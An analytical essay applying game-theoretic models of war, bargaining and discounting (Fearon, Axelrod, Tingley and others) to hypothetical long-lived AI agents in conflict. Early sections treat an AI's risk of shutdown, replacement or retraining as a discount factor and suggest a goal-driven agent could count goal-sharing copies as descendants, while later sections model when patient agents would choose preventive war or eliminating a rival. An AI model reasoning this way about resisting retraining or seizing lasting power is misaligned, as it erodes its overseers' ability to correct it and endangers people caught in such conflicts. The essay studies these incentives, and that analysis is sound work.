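# Discount rates, patience and incentives for war among long-lived AI agents

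## How discounting enters the choice between war and a deal

An agent discounts the future when it gives a payoff less weight the later it arrives. Political scientists use discounting to explain why some rivals settle their disputes while others fight. The same models are relevant to advanced AI agents, which may one day control resources, pursue goals over very long periods and come into conflict with one another. A human leader has a few decades to enjoy a victory or a peace, but an AI agent that expected to run for millennia could give a distant century almost as much weight as the present one. It is not obvious whether that should make it more peaceful or more warlike. In the formal models, war means any wasteful attempt to settle by force what the two sides could have divided by agreement, so it need not involve armies.

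### Rates, factors and long horizons

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later. The discount rate, r, measures how fast that weight falls each year. With one-year periods, δ = 1/(1 + r), and a payoff t years away has weight δᵗ. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this model in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts that other economists adopted it almost at once, although Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way.

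Small differences in r become enormous over long periods:

| Yearly rate r | Discount factor δ | Present value of 100 units due in 100 years | Present value of 1 unit every year forever, starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | 0.76 | 21 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 37 | 101 |
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 99 | 10,001 |

The last column, 1/(1 − δ), matters most for war because a war causes losses now and may benefit the winner every year afterwards. Humans are at the impatient end of the scale. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which the average adult's discount rate was about 33% a year. At that rate, a payoff ten years away loses about 94% of its value. Macroeconomic models usually assume a rate closer to 5%.

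### Impatience and the risk of ending

An agent can discount heavily without being impatient. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for wanting a benefit sooner. An agent might discount a later benefit, for example, because it may not be around to receive it. The Scottish economist John Rae made this point in 1834, observing that sailors and soldiers spend freely while people in safe jobs and healthy climates save.

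For an AI agent, the danger is that someone will shut it down, replace it, or retrain it to have different goals. Suppose the agent has no time preference but faces a 2% risk of ending each year. If it cares only about payoffs it survives to receive, its 0.98 chance of lasting another year acts as its discount factor, δ. An agent that is certain to survive but discounts at 2% has a δ of 0.9804. The first agent gives a payoff a century away 13.3% of its full weight and the second gives it 13.8%, so an observer could hardly tell them apart. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, state the link exactly for reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by reward: a known, constant hazard λ gives δ = e^(−λ), the chance that the task continues for another step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes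 the reverse conversion, which removes the discounting from a decision problem and adds a final state that the agent may enter at each step. Experimenters use this equivalence when they set the probability that a game continues for another round, because they cannot make their subjects more patient.

The match fails when the agent does not know how large the risk is. An agent's best guess might be a hazard of 2% a year, though it thinks the true figure could well be much lower or higher. Under one standard distribution for that uncertainty, which Fedus and colleagues take from earlier work in biology, the agent's weight on a payoff t years away is 1/(1 + 0.02t). After a century that weight is a third, compared with 13.5% for an agent who is sure of the 2%. After a thousand years it is still nearly 5%, compared with about two billionths for the sure agent. Each year the agent survives is evidence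 that the risk was low all along, so an agent who is unsure of the risk can be more patient about the far future than one who is sure of the average risk.

A hazard also differs from a taste for the present in that the agent may be able to change it. War usually raises the hazard, but if the rival is the main threat to the agent's survival, destroying the rival lowers it and makes the whole future worth more. Two agents with the same δ today could therefore choose differently, depending on why they discount the future.

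An agent's discount rate also depends on what it counts as its end. Growiec and Prettner separate a person's own yearly risk of death, m, from the yearly risk of human extinction, M. A purely selfish person with no time preference weights the next period by (1 − M)(1 − m). Someone who cares about descendants as much as about themselves, in a family line of constant size, weights it by 1 − M alone, because births offset individual deaths but not extinction. Growiec and Prettner wrote about people, so applying their result to machines is an inference, though a fairly natural one. An AI agent that cares about a goal more than about its own continuation can treat a copy, or a successor with the same goal, as a descendant. If m is 2% and M is 0.1%, this lowers its effective discount rate from about 2.1% to 0.1%. The risk of retraining raises the rate, because the machine would carry on but nothing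 would be left pursuing the goal.

### How patient a long-lived AI would be

Long-lived AI agents might discount the future very little, partly because they would not age and their operators could back them up. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, trace discounting to intrinsic impatience, to hazards, and to standards of value that shift over time, as money does under inflation. They also report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in humans and animals. Most animal impatience must then have another cause, and there is no clear reason for a machine to share it.

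In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found that language models discount three to eight times less steeply than people do, but their other results show that this figure is not very reliable. When they asked a small model to reason step by step before answering, it became more biased towards the present, while a model twice the size became oddly patient. They also offered the smaller model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, under a deadline that only the six-month payment could meet. About half the time, it chose the ten-year payment, which would arrive too late. The strongest commercial models in their comparison chose correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes tests that varied the delay before a later payment and the premium for waiting. A consistent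 discounter picks the later payment more often as the premium rises and less often as the delay grows, but most of the models, including several reasoning models, did not show that pattern. Many current systems may therefore not have a stable discount rate.

The first reason to doubt that AI agents will have near-zero discount rates is how they are trained. Reinforcement learning usually includes a discount factor, so that agents are "made impatient by design", as Tannira and Bettencourt put it, mostly for computational convenience. With δ = 0.99 per step, a reward a thousand steps away has a weight of about 0.00004. If a step lasts one second, that reward is less than seventeen minutes away. But the discount factor may not show how patient the trained agent will be, because it is a setting of the learning algorithm and the agent might pursue its goals over a different horizon. Developers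 also have a motive to make agents discount less, because such agents can do much better on complex tasks. And patience may be adjustable after training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a signal to a model's internal activations, which multiplied its odds of favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4.

Uncertain survival is a simpler objection. If there is an even chance each year that the developer will replace an agent with one that has other goals, the agent's δ cannot exceed 0.5, however patient it is by nature. An agent's goals may also be limited in time or amount. If its task is to finish a project by March, the weight it puts on the future drops to zero at the deadline instead of declining gradually. An agent that wants only a fixed amount of something gains nothing from holding a larger share forever.

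So near-zero discounting can only be an assumption about one possible kind of agent. It is worth studying because such an agent would have the most to gain from a lasting victory and the most to lose if a lasting peace collapsed.

### Fearon's puzzle

Wars recur despite the losses they cause, and the usual explanation is that each side expected to gain more than it would lose. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that this doesn't explain why the two sides fail to make a deal instead. If they could foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting.

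Two rivals, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take the whole prize, and each side would use up resources worth 10 in fighting. War is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than 70. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to war, here those that give A between 50 and 70. Its width is 20, the total value of the resources the two would use up in fighting. A's greater strength moves the range in A's favour but does not remove it.

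The result assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the rivals can divide the prize finely enough. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, judge that this view of war as failed bargaining has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks. They think its main challenge is that real decision-makers may not be rational. That worry extends to machines, since many language models are erratic in how they weigh the present against the future.

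### Why deals fail

One of Fearon's two main answers to his puzzle is that the sides have private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Suppose that in the example A puts its chance of winning at 60%, while B knows something about its own forces that A does not and puts its own chance at 65%. A will then accept no less than 50 and B no less than 55, which together exceed the prize of 100. Telling A the truth may not help, because a weak rival would make the same claim as a strong one. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct the Russians without revealing the plans its chances depended on.

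Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which a deal better than war fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers mutual peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. A longer future does not help them, since the victim of a betrayal will not be around to retaliate. A and B can face the same problem. If A's chance of victory is 75% when A strikes first and 45% when B does, A needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, while B will attack unless A's share is 55 or less. A division of 60 to 40 would still leave both better off than an open war, but neither could trust the other to respect it.

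Scholars dispute which of the two answers matters more. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, the political scientist Robert Powell grants that uncertainty helps to start wars but doubts that it keeps them going. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, and by then the fighters surely knew each other's strength. Powell also treats a third proposed cause of war, a prize that can't be divided, as a commitment problem. Rivals could draw lots for such a prize, as Fearon says Mafia bosses have done for construction contracts. The difficulty, Powell argues, is getting the loser to abide by the result.

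### What patience changes

So far the prize has been a single lump, and time has not mattered. In Fearon's model of repeated bargaining, the prize yields 1 unit every year, and whoever wins a war keeps the whole stream permanently. If A wins with probability p and fighting reduces each side's payoff by c, war is worth p/(1 − δ) − c to A, where δ is the annual discount factor. A constant share x of the yearly yield is worth x/(1 − δ). A therefore prefers peace when x is greater than p − c(1 − δ), and B likewise prefers it when x is less than p + c(1 − δ).

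Suppose the war costs each side 2.1 years of the prize's full yield, and A's chance of winning is still 60%. At a discount rate of 5%, the bargaining range runs from 50% to 70%, as before. At 1% it narrows to 57.9% to 62.1%, and at 0.01% to 59.98% to 60.02%. The range narrows because the cost of war stays the same while the prize's present value grows from 21 years' yield to more than 10,000.

Two perfectly informed rivals could still avoid war by agreeing on 60% when the range is narrow, but they have very little room for error. If B thinks A's chance is 59%, one point below A's own estimate, the disagreement barely matters at a discount rate of 5%, but at 0.01% it leaves no deal both would accept. All of this depends on the damage being temporary. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, notes that a cost confined to one period fades to nothing as δ approaches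 1, so he also lets war destroy a share of all future output. If that permanent loss is 20%, war is worth 48% of the stream to A and 32% to B, and the range runs from 48% to 68% whatever the discount rate.

Patience can strengthen the incentives for both peace and war. It raises the value of lasting cooperation, which makes the threat to withdraw cooperation from a rival who cheats more effective. Losing a benefit of 1 unit a year, starting next year, is equivalent to losing 20 units today at a discount rate of 5% and 10,000 at 0.01%. But patience raises the value of a lasting gain in power by the same multiple. One extra percentage point of the prize, held forever, is worth about a fifth of the whole prize's annual yield at 5% and 100 times that yield at 0.01%. An agent that expects a rival to overtake it has a similar reason to strike early. Which effect is stronger depends on what a war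 would change permanently and which promises the rivals can keep.

The same tension can appear inside a peaceful negotiation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, separates bargaining over an agreement's terms from enforcing it later. A long shadow of the future, meaning that later dealings weigh heavily in today's decision, makes enforcement easier. But it also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because both will live with the result for a long time.

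## Rivals of constant strength who meet again and again

Patience does the most to keep peace when the rivals' relative strength stays constant and their dealings have no foreseeable end. Either side can take advantage of the other today, but the other can retaliate later. Game theorists study this situation with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. For rival powers, cooperating might mean leaving each other's territory or computers alone, and defecting might mean raiding them.

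Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses these payoffs for each round:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A defects | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If there is only one round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both players therefore defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

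### How retaliation supports peace

Repetition lets players base their later moves on earlier ones. A player using a trigger strategy cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Defecting against such a player gains 2 units now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 units in every later round (1 instead of 3). With a discount factor of δ, the later losses have a present value of 2δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 2 when δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 and defection only 14. At δ = 0.3, cooperation is worth 4.3 and defection 5.4, so the threat of permanent defection does not deter a player from defecting.

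Permanent retaliation is harsh, and patient players can sustain cooperation with a milder punishment. If each betrayal leads to two rounds of mutual defection before cooperation resumes, the threat is sufficient when δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of about 0.62 or more. A limited punishment is useful if a player may mistake an accident for an attack. Tit for tat, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is also forgiving. It won both of Axelrod's computer tournaments, the second against a field of 62 entries. But a player facing tit for tat can alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5 and 0 in turn, and this beats a steady 3 unless δ is at least 2/3.

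Axelrod found the same logic in the trenches of the First World War. Where the same small units faced each other for long periods, soldiers often disobeyed orders and avoided shooting to kill, as long as the other side did the same.

Patience does not help sustain cooperation if both players know which round will be the last. No one can retaliate after that round, so both defect in it. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two AI agents with a known, shared shutdown date would face this problem, however little they discounted the future.

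### The folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version for players who discount the future. In a two-player game, if δ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium produces any average payoffs that the players could achieve together, provided that each gets more than the other could hold it down to. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and here it must also be in the players' interest to carry out their threats when the time comes. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition. It can fail if the players' payoffs always rise and fall together, because the others then cannot punish one player without hurting themselves equally.

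Patience makes peace possible between such rivals, but it doesn't guarantee peace or fair terms. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting. Patient players can sustain cooperation that gives them 3 each, but they can also sustain much less equal arrangements. Suppose B always cooperates while A defects every other round. A averages about 4 and B about 1.5, and a patient B accepts this if refusing would lead to permanent mutual defection, which gives B only 1. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every δ, since a player who expects the other to defect forever gains nothing by cooperating.

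Fudenberg and Maskin also found a partial solution to the last-round problem. Cooperation can last through most of a long game with a known end if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is "crazy", meaning committed to retaliating even when that is against its own interests.

### A laboratory test

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) tested whether people cooperate more when future rounds are more likely, as the theory implies. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles played prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. The continuation probability was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the expected length was one, two or four rounds. In the other sessions, the students knew that the games would last exactly one, two or four rounds. These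 sessions served as a control because people might cooperate more in longer games even when no one can retaliate at the end.

The students were still learning during the first three games of each treatment. After those games, they cooperated about 9% of the time when the chance of another round was 0, 27% when it was 1/2 and 38% when it was 3/4. In the fourth round, they cooperated 35% of the time if the game might continue but only 11% if they knew that round was the last.

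Dal Bó also compared two sets of payoffs:

| Points per round | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 65 each | 75 each |
| Both defect | 35 each | 45 each |
| One defects alone | 100 for the defector, 10 for the other | 100 for the defector, 10 for the other |
| Lowest δ at which a trigger strategy works | 0.54 | 0.45 |

A continuation probability of 1/2 lies between the two thresholds, so theory rules out lasting cooperation in the first game but allows it in the second. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second.

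This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but cooperation was far from universal. Even with a continuation probability of 3/4, both players defected in nearly half of all rounds. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó's 2011 follow-up with Guillaume Fréchette, had each subject play between 23 and 77 repeated games. Where cooperation was not an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience. The stakes in the 2005 experiment were also small. The temptation to defect was typically worth about 12 cents, and the expected length of four rounds is very short for an immortal agent. Researchers have since run similar games with language models.

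### When an attack can end the game

Axelrod assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. The students in Dal Bó's experiment could do neither. But a real attack may leave no one to retaliate, as in Fearon's example of a gunslinger who kills his rival by stealth.

The following calculation is original to this report and adds elimination to Axelrod's payoffs. Suppose that defecting against a cooperating rival eliminates that rival with probability k. The survivor then controls everything the two used to share, which is worth 6 a round. If the rival survives, both sides defect forever and each get 1 a round.

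1. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ).
2. Attacking is worth 5 now. From the next round on, it is worth 6 a round with probability k and 1 a round with probability 1 − k, an average of 1 + 5k. The total is 5 + δ(1 + 5k)/(1 − δ).
3. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that cooperation survives when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(1 + 5k).
4. Solving for k gives k ≤ 0.8 − 0.4/δ.

| δ | Highest k at which cooperation survives |
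|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.396 |
| approaching 1 | 0.40 |

More patience lets the rivals tolerate a somewhat greater danger of elimination, but the limit on k never passes 0.4. As δ approaches 1, the 5 units from the first round stop mattering, and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 1 + 5k. If k is 0.5, the rivals cannot keep the peace however patient they are, and the advantage of attacking over cooperating grows with patience, from 2.5 units at δ = 0.5 to 51.5 units at δ = 0.99.

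The figure of 0.4 depends heavily on what follows a failed attack. Suppose the two sides instead fight on, with even chances, until one eliminates the other. A very patient attacker whose first strike fails can then expect an average of 3 a round, the same as in peace, so any k above zero makes attacking worthwhile. A war that permanently destroyed 20% of all output would restore some deterrence. Sole control would then be worth 4.8 a round and an even fight 2.4, so a very patient agent would keep the peace if k were at most 0.25. The economist Thomas Wiseman has proved a more pessimistic theorem for rivals whose strength fluctuates, in which patient rivals may fight until at most one remains.

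### Holding out for terms that will last

Even when rivals cannot eliminate each other and can enforce an agreement through retaliation, they still have to choose one. Fearon uses a two-stage model to argue that a long future makes this choice harder. Two states first choose between two deals, each favoring a different state, and both hold out until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal, with permanent retaliation against cheating.

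In the second stage, patience helps make deals enforceable. A deal is enforceable if the discount rate r, multiplied by the time it takes to detect cheating, stays below a ceiling. Halving r therefore lets the two sides tolerate twice the detection delay. If both states would lose equally from non-cooperation, the ceiling is lower for a lopsided deal, because the side with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat. Patience makes more of these lopsided deals enforceable too, which gives the two sides more to bargain over.

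The first stage is a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer losses while they wait and the first to quit gives up the prize. State 1 gets x a year under the deal it prefers and y under the other, and it loses c₁ for each year without agreement. State 2 gets the rest of a total of 1 under either deal and loses c₂ for each year without agreement. If State 1 holds out a little longer, it forgoes y and loses c₁ for that time, but State 2 may give in, which would gain State 1 (x − y)/r.

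In the equilibria with delay, each side is just indifferent between waiting and giving in. State 2 must therefore concede at a yearly rate of r(y + c₁)/(x − y), and a similar formula holds for State 1. When r falls, the prize grows but a year of waiting costs the same. The balance holds only if both sides concede less readily. The average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In an example from Fearon, the winner gets 1 a year, the loser gets 0, each side loses 5 per year of delay, and the discount rate r is 10%. The average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63%. By the same formula, the delay averages 10 years at a discount rate of 1% and 1,000 years at 0.01%.

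To an agent with that discount rate, a thousand-year standoff takes up only about a tenth of the future's present value. That proportion is the same at every discount rate, and so is the proportion of value wasted, which is very high. In the example, the waiting costs cancel out everything the two sides would have gained by agreeing at once. Patience makes the standoff last more years without making it a larger loss by the agents' own accounting, but the number of years is what matters to anyone else caught up in it. The wait need not be peaceful, since Fearon notes that the model also fits attempts to renegotiate after a trade war or another costly conflict has begun.

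Private information produces the same effect. In a second version, each state loses between 1 and 2 for every year it waits, and only that state knows the exact amount. States that lose less wait longer, and their waiting shows that they lose less. When delay does less harm, a state must wait longer to prove the same thing. Fearon puts the average delay at about 1/r, but his formulas give that as the average time the more stubborn side is prepared to wait. Agreement comes when the other side gives in, after about 0.31/r. Both figures grow without limit as r approaches zero.

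The result is weaker when the rivals can compromise. In standard bargaining models, rivals who know what each other wants and can propose any division agree immediately at any discount rate. With private information, some models imply endless delay as r approaches zero and others imply no delay. Fearon suggests that states make so few offers partly because each new one requires a consensus among ministries and interest groups at home. A single AI agent might not need such a consensus, but it could still have reason to hide how much delay it could tolerate.

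The historical evidence fits Fearon's view fairly well. Studies of negotiations over arms, trade and finance often find that talks stalled over the terms rather than fears of cheating. For example, researchers found little sign that such fears got in the way at the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy. But states may negotiate seriously only when they already expect that they can enforce a deal, so these cases could understate the problem of cheating.

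### War as punishment for a failed bargain

Rivals may also fight after reaching a bargain, because one cannot tell whether the other is keeping to it. Yared (2010), in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, models an aggressive country that repeatedly seeks concessions from another. In each period, the aggressor either takes them by war or lets the other country hand them over peacefully. Sometimes the other country can't pay, perhaps because its legislature refuses the money, but the aggressor sees only that nothing has arrived. Neither side can commit itself in advance, so the other country may keep its money once the threat has passed, and the aggressor may attack even after being paid.

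If the countries met only once, the payer would hand over nothing, so the aggressor would fight. If they met repeatedly and the aggressor could see what the payer could afford, sufficiently patient countries could have permanent peace, because the aggressor would never have to carry out its threat of war. Private information makes permanent peace impossible, because the payer would always claim to be unable to pay if missed payments had no consequences. The aggressor must therefore go to war over some missed payments, including some that the payer really could not afford. Both sides know that the war is wasteful when it comes, but the payments would stop without the prospect of it.

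In the model, the aggressor first punishes a missed payment by demanding more next time, which penalises the payer without destroying anything. After a run of missed payments, the demands become so large that only the threat of war can enforce them. Yared compares this with US dealings with the Barbary States of North Africa, which demanded tribute for the safe passage of American ships. The United States repeatedly missed payments, the ruler of Tripoli raised his demands, and war followed in 1801. It ended in 1805 with some of the debt forgiven and the tribute arrangement still in place. Further missed payments led to a second war in 1815, which the United States won, ending the tribute.

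A war in this model can end with the payer getting another chance, or it can become total war, in which the two sides fight forever and never negotiate again. In the long run, wars remain temporary only if the countries are patient enough, war does enough damage and concessions are a light enough burden. A patient payer has so much to lose from total war that the aggressor can get payments without resorting to it, and can forgive the payer after a round of fighting. An impatient payer cares less about future punishment, so the aggressor eventually has to resort to total war, the most severe punishment available.

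In Yared's model, even very patient countries still fight occasionally, because patience does not reveal whether a country that missed a payment could have made it. Two AI agents might gain more from a reliable way to inspect each other's accounts than from becoming even more patient. Patience has such a benign effect in the model partly because no war is decisive, so the aggressor cannot win a lasting gain in power.

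## A rival about to become stronger once

A side that expects its rival to grow stronger may start a preventive war, fighting while its own chances are still good. An AI agent might face this choice if a rival were a year away from finishing a new weapon or a much larger data centre. Fearon modelled the simplest case, in which power shifts once and then stays where it is. Both sides know exactly how large the shift will be and that war is wasteful. They may fight anyway, and patience makes war harder to avoid.

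### Fearon's condition

The prize again yields 1 unit a year, and war takes c from each side once and gives the winner the whole yield for good. Each year A demands a share, and B either accepts what is left or goes to war. A is the rising side, so its chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and a higher p₂ in every later year. We can find out whether B fights this year by working backwards from the later years.

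1. From the second year on, war is worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c to B. A has no reason to offer more than that, so this is also what later peace is worth to B.
2. In the first year, the most A can give B is the whole yield of 1 unit. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c] to B.
3. War in the first year is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c to B.
4. B fights if war is worth more than the best possible peace. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives the condition for preventive war:

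δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

When the condition holds, B rejects anything A could offer in the first year, including the entire yield.

### Why a whole year's prize is not enough

A will later leave B with only what B could get by fighting, so accepting A's offer is worth the same to B as taking this year's yield and then fighting next year at worse odds. B therefore compares fighting now with waiting a year to fight.

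Waiting has two advantages. B gets all of this year's yield instead of the fraction 1 − p₁ that it could expect from war, which is a gain of at most p₁. It also pays for the war a year later, which saves c(1 − δ). The disadvantage is that B loses p₂ − p₁ of the yield in every later year, and at a discount rate of r that loss is worth (p₂ − p₁)/r today. B therefore fights when

(p₂ − p₁)/r > p₁ + c(1 − δ),

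which is Fearon's condition rearranged. The right-hand side can never be much more than a year's yield unless the war is very costly, but the left-hand side grows without limit as r falls.

Suppose that A's chance of victory is about to rise from 50% to 52%, and that war costs each side a fifth of a year's yield (c = 0.2):

| Yearly rate r | What B loses by waiting, in years of yield | The most B can gain by waiting | Outcome | Smallest rise in A's chance that leads to war |
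|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.51 | Peace | 2.5 percentage points |
| 1% | 2 | 0.50 | War | 0.5 points |
| 0.01% | 200 | 0.50 | War | 0.005 points |

War replaces peace when the discount rate falls below about 3.9% (a δ above about 0.962). At 5%, A can still prevent war by giving B 89% of the first year's yield and then taking 53% of each later year's yield. At 1%, no first-year offer is large enough to prevent war.

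War at a 1% discount rate is still wasteful, because fighting now is worth 50.3 units to each side, while an even split forever would be worth 50.5. A would gladly promise to keep to an even split, but B can't rely on that promise because it knows that from next year A could demand 52.2% and B would give in. Fearon points out that B has a commitment problem too. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms, A would gain nothing from its new strength, and B would have no need to fight now.

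This applies even if B does not fear an attack. In Fearon's words, the declining side fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. His example is German leaders in 1914, who worried about the rapid growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise not to. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

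### The limit of extreme patience

As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side of Fearon's condition shrinks to zero and the left-hand side approaches p₂ − p₁, so any expected rise in A's strength is enough for war. For an agent that is patient but not perfectly patient, the smallest rise that leads to war is roughly p₁ times r.

A higher cost of war hardly changes this. If c were ten times larger, at two years of yield, the smallest rise that leads to war at a discount rate of 1% would increase only from 0.50 to 0.52 percentage points. Accepting A's offer only delays B's loss by one year, because A will then use the threat of war to reduce B's share by the same amount as the cost of war.

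Uncertainty about the rise doesn't reduce the incentive for war much. B's payoffs depend only on the average of A's possible future chances, so a 1% probability of a two-point rise counts the same as a certain rise of 0.02 points. That is four times the smallest rise that would make an agent with a discount rate of 0.01% prefer war. Probably no real agent could forecast a military balance that precisely, but the result suggests that two very patient rivals in this position would tolerate almost no change in their relative strength.

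The rule of thumb also implies that a weak rival's growth is more dangerous than a strong one's. If A's chance of victory is 10%, a rise of 0.1 percentage points is enough for war at a discount rate of 1%. B already expects to win most of the prize by fighting, so even giving B the whole first-year yield adds little. Schub's *Unfair Fights* derives the same relationship from a bargaining model and reports that data on past conflicts support it.

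### Tingley's experiment

It is hard to test from history whether patience makes preventive war more likely, because no one can measure how much past leaders cared about the distant future. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested the model in a laboratory instead. In the experiment, 72 students, 36 in each of two treatments, played Fearon's game in anonymous pairs for money. In each round, A offered B a share of 1 point. If B rejected the offer, both players lost 0.2 points and a lottery decided which player received the full point in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery was 30% in the first round and 70% from the second round on.

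The continuation probability, which represented δ, was 0.3 in one treatment and 0.7 in the other. With these payoffs, Fearon's condition predicts war when δ is above 0.5. At 0.7, B could expect 2.13 points from fighting in the first round but at most 1.56 from accepting, even if A offered everything. At 0.3, A could avoid war by offering 0.73. Tingley chose the numbers so that a game of exactly two rounds would not lead to war. The prediction of war therefore depends on the rounds after the second.

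Each student played against all 11 others in the session and then did so a second time. In this second repetition, when the students had more experience, B players rejected first-round offers at these rates:

| Size of the offer to B | Rejected at δ = 0.3 | Rejected at δ = 0.7 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 or more | 45% | 61% | below 0.05 |
| 0.7 or more | 35% | 61% | below 0.01 |

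The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in the predicted direction if the length of the future made no difference. The evidence is fairly weak for all offers together but much stronger for generous offers, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast. A players also offered more when the game was likely to continue, which hides part of the effect in the overall figures.

Experience seems to have mattered, since the overall rejection rates were almost identical in the first repetition, at 55% and 54%. Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 treatment with a game theory class, some of whom had just heard a lecture on how repetition can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Those students made higher offers but were also 9 percentage points more likely to reject them, although the margin of error on the difference in rejections includes zero.

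The result that fits the theory worst is the 51% rejection rate at δ = 0.3, where the theory predicts no fighting. This is partly because A players offered too little. Their average offer was 0.63, and a B player who understood the game would reject anything below 0.73. Even an offer of 0.7 falls slightly short, though rejecting it gains B only about 0.03 points. Some B players may also have rejected offers out of confusion or a sense of unfairness. At δ = 0.7, the theory predicts that B will always fight, but B players accepted 37% of offers, giving up at least 0.57 points in expectation each time. The model predicted the direction of the change much better than the amount of fighting, and most of the fighting at δ = 0.7 cannot be attributed to the longer future.

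Tingley acknowledges that he varied the chance that the game would continue, not the students' time preference. All payoffs came within a session of about an hour, so the experiment could not show how people weigh the distant future. As in Dal Bó's experiment, even the longer games were short, lasting between three and four rounds on average.

### Changing the shift, the cost and the power to commit

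Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested other parts of the theory while keeping the length of the game fixed. Their students bargained over 10 tokens in each of two stages. The declining player could fight for all 20 tokens at either stage, with an 80% chance of winning in the first and 30% in the second. Fighting cost each side 5 tokens. Since war in the first stage was worth 11 tokens on average, an offer of all 10 could not prevent it. The other treatments each changed one feature of this baseline:

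| Treatment | Theory predicts | Games with a preventive war |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Declining player's first-stage chance is 70% | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player can make a binding second-stage offer | Peace | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |
| Players exchange messages first | War | 28.9% |
| Same two players repeat the game 20 times | War | 37.4% |

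Theory again predicts the direction of effects better than their size. Binding offers reduced the number of wars less than one might expect, partly because rising players often offered too little. In 42% of cases, their offers totalled less than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from fighting. Free conversation worked better, although in theory it should have no effect.

The last treatment, in which players repeated the whole game with the same partner, is the most relevant to patience. Players had a longer future together and fought less, whereas in Tingley's experiment a longer future led to more fighting. The results probably differ because each new game in the later experiment restored the original balance of power. A player who lost power in one game regained it in the next, and could then reward or punish the other player.

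The laboratory evidence also bears on the dispute over whether private information or commitment problems matter more. *Rationalist Experiments on War*, a 2015 study, found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, adding private information made no significant difference.

### Assumptions behind the result

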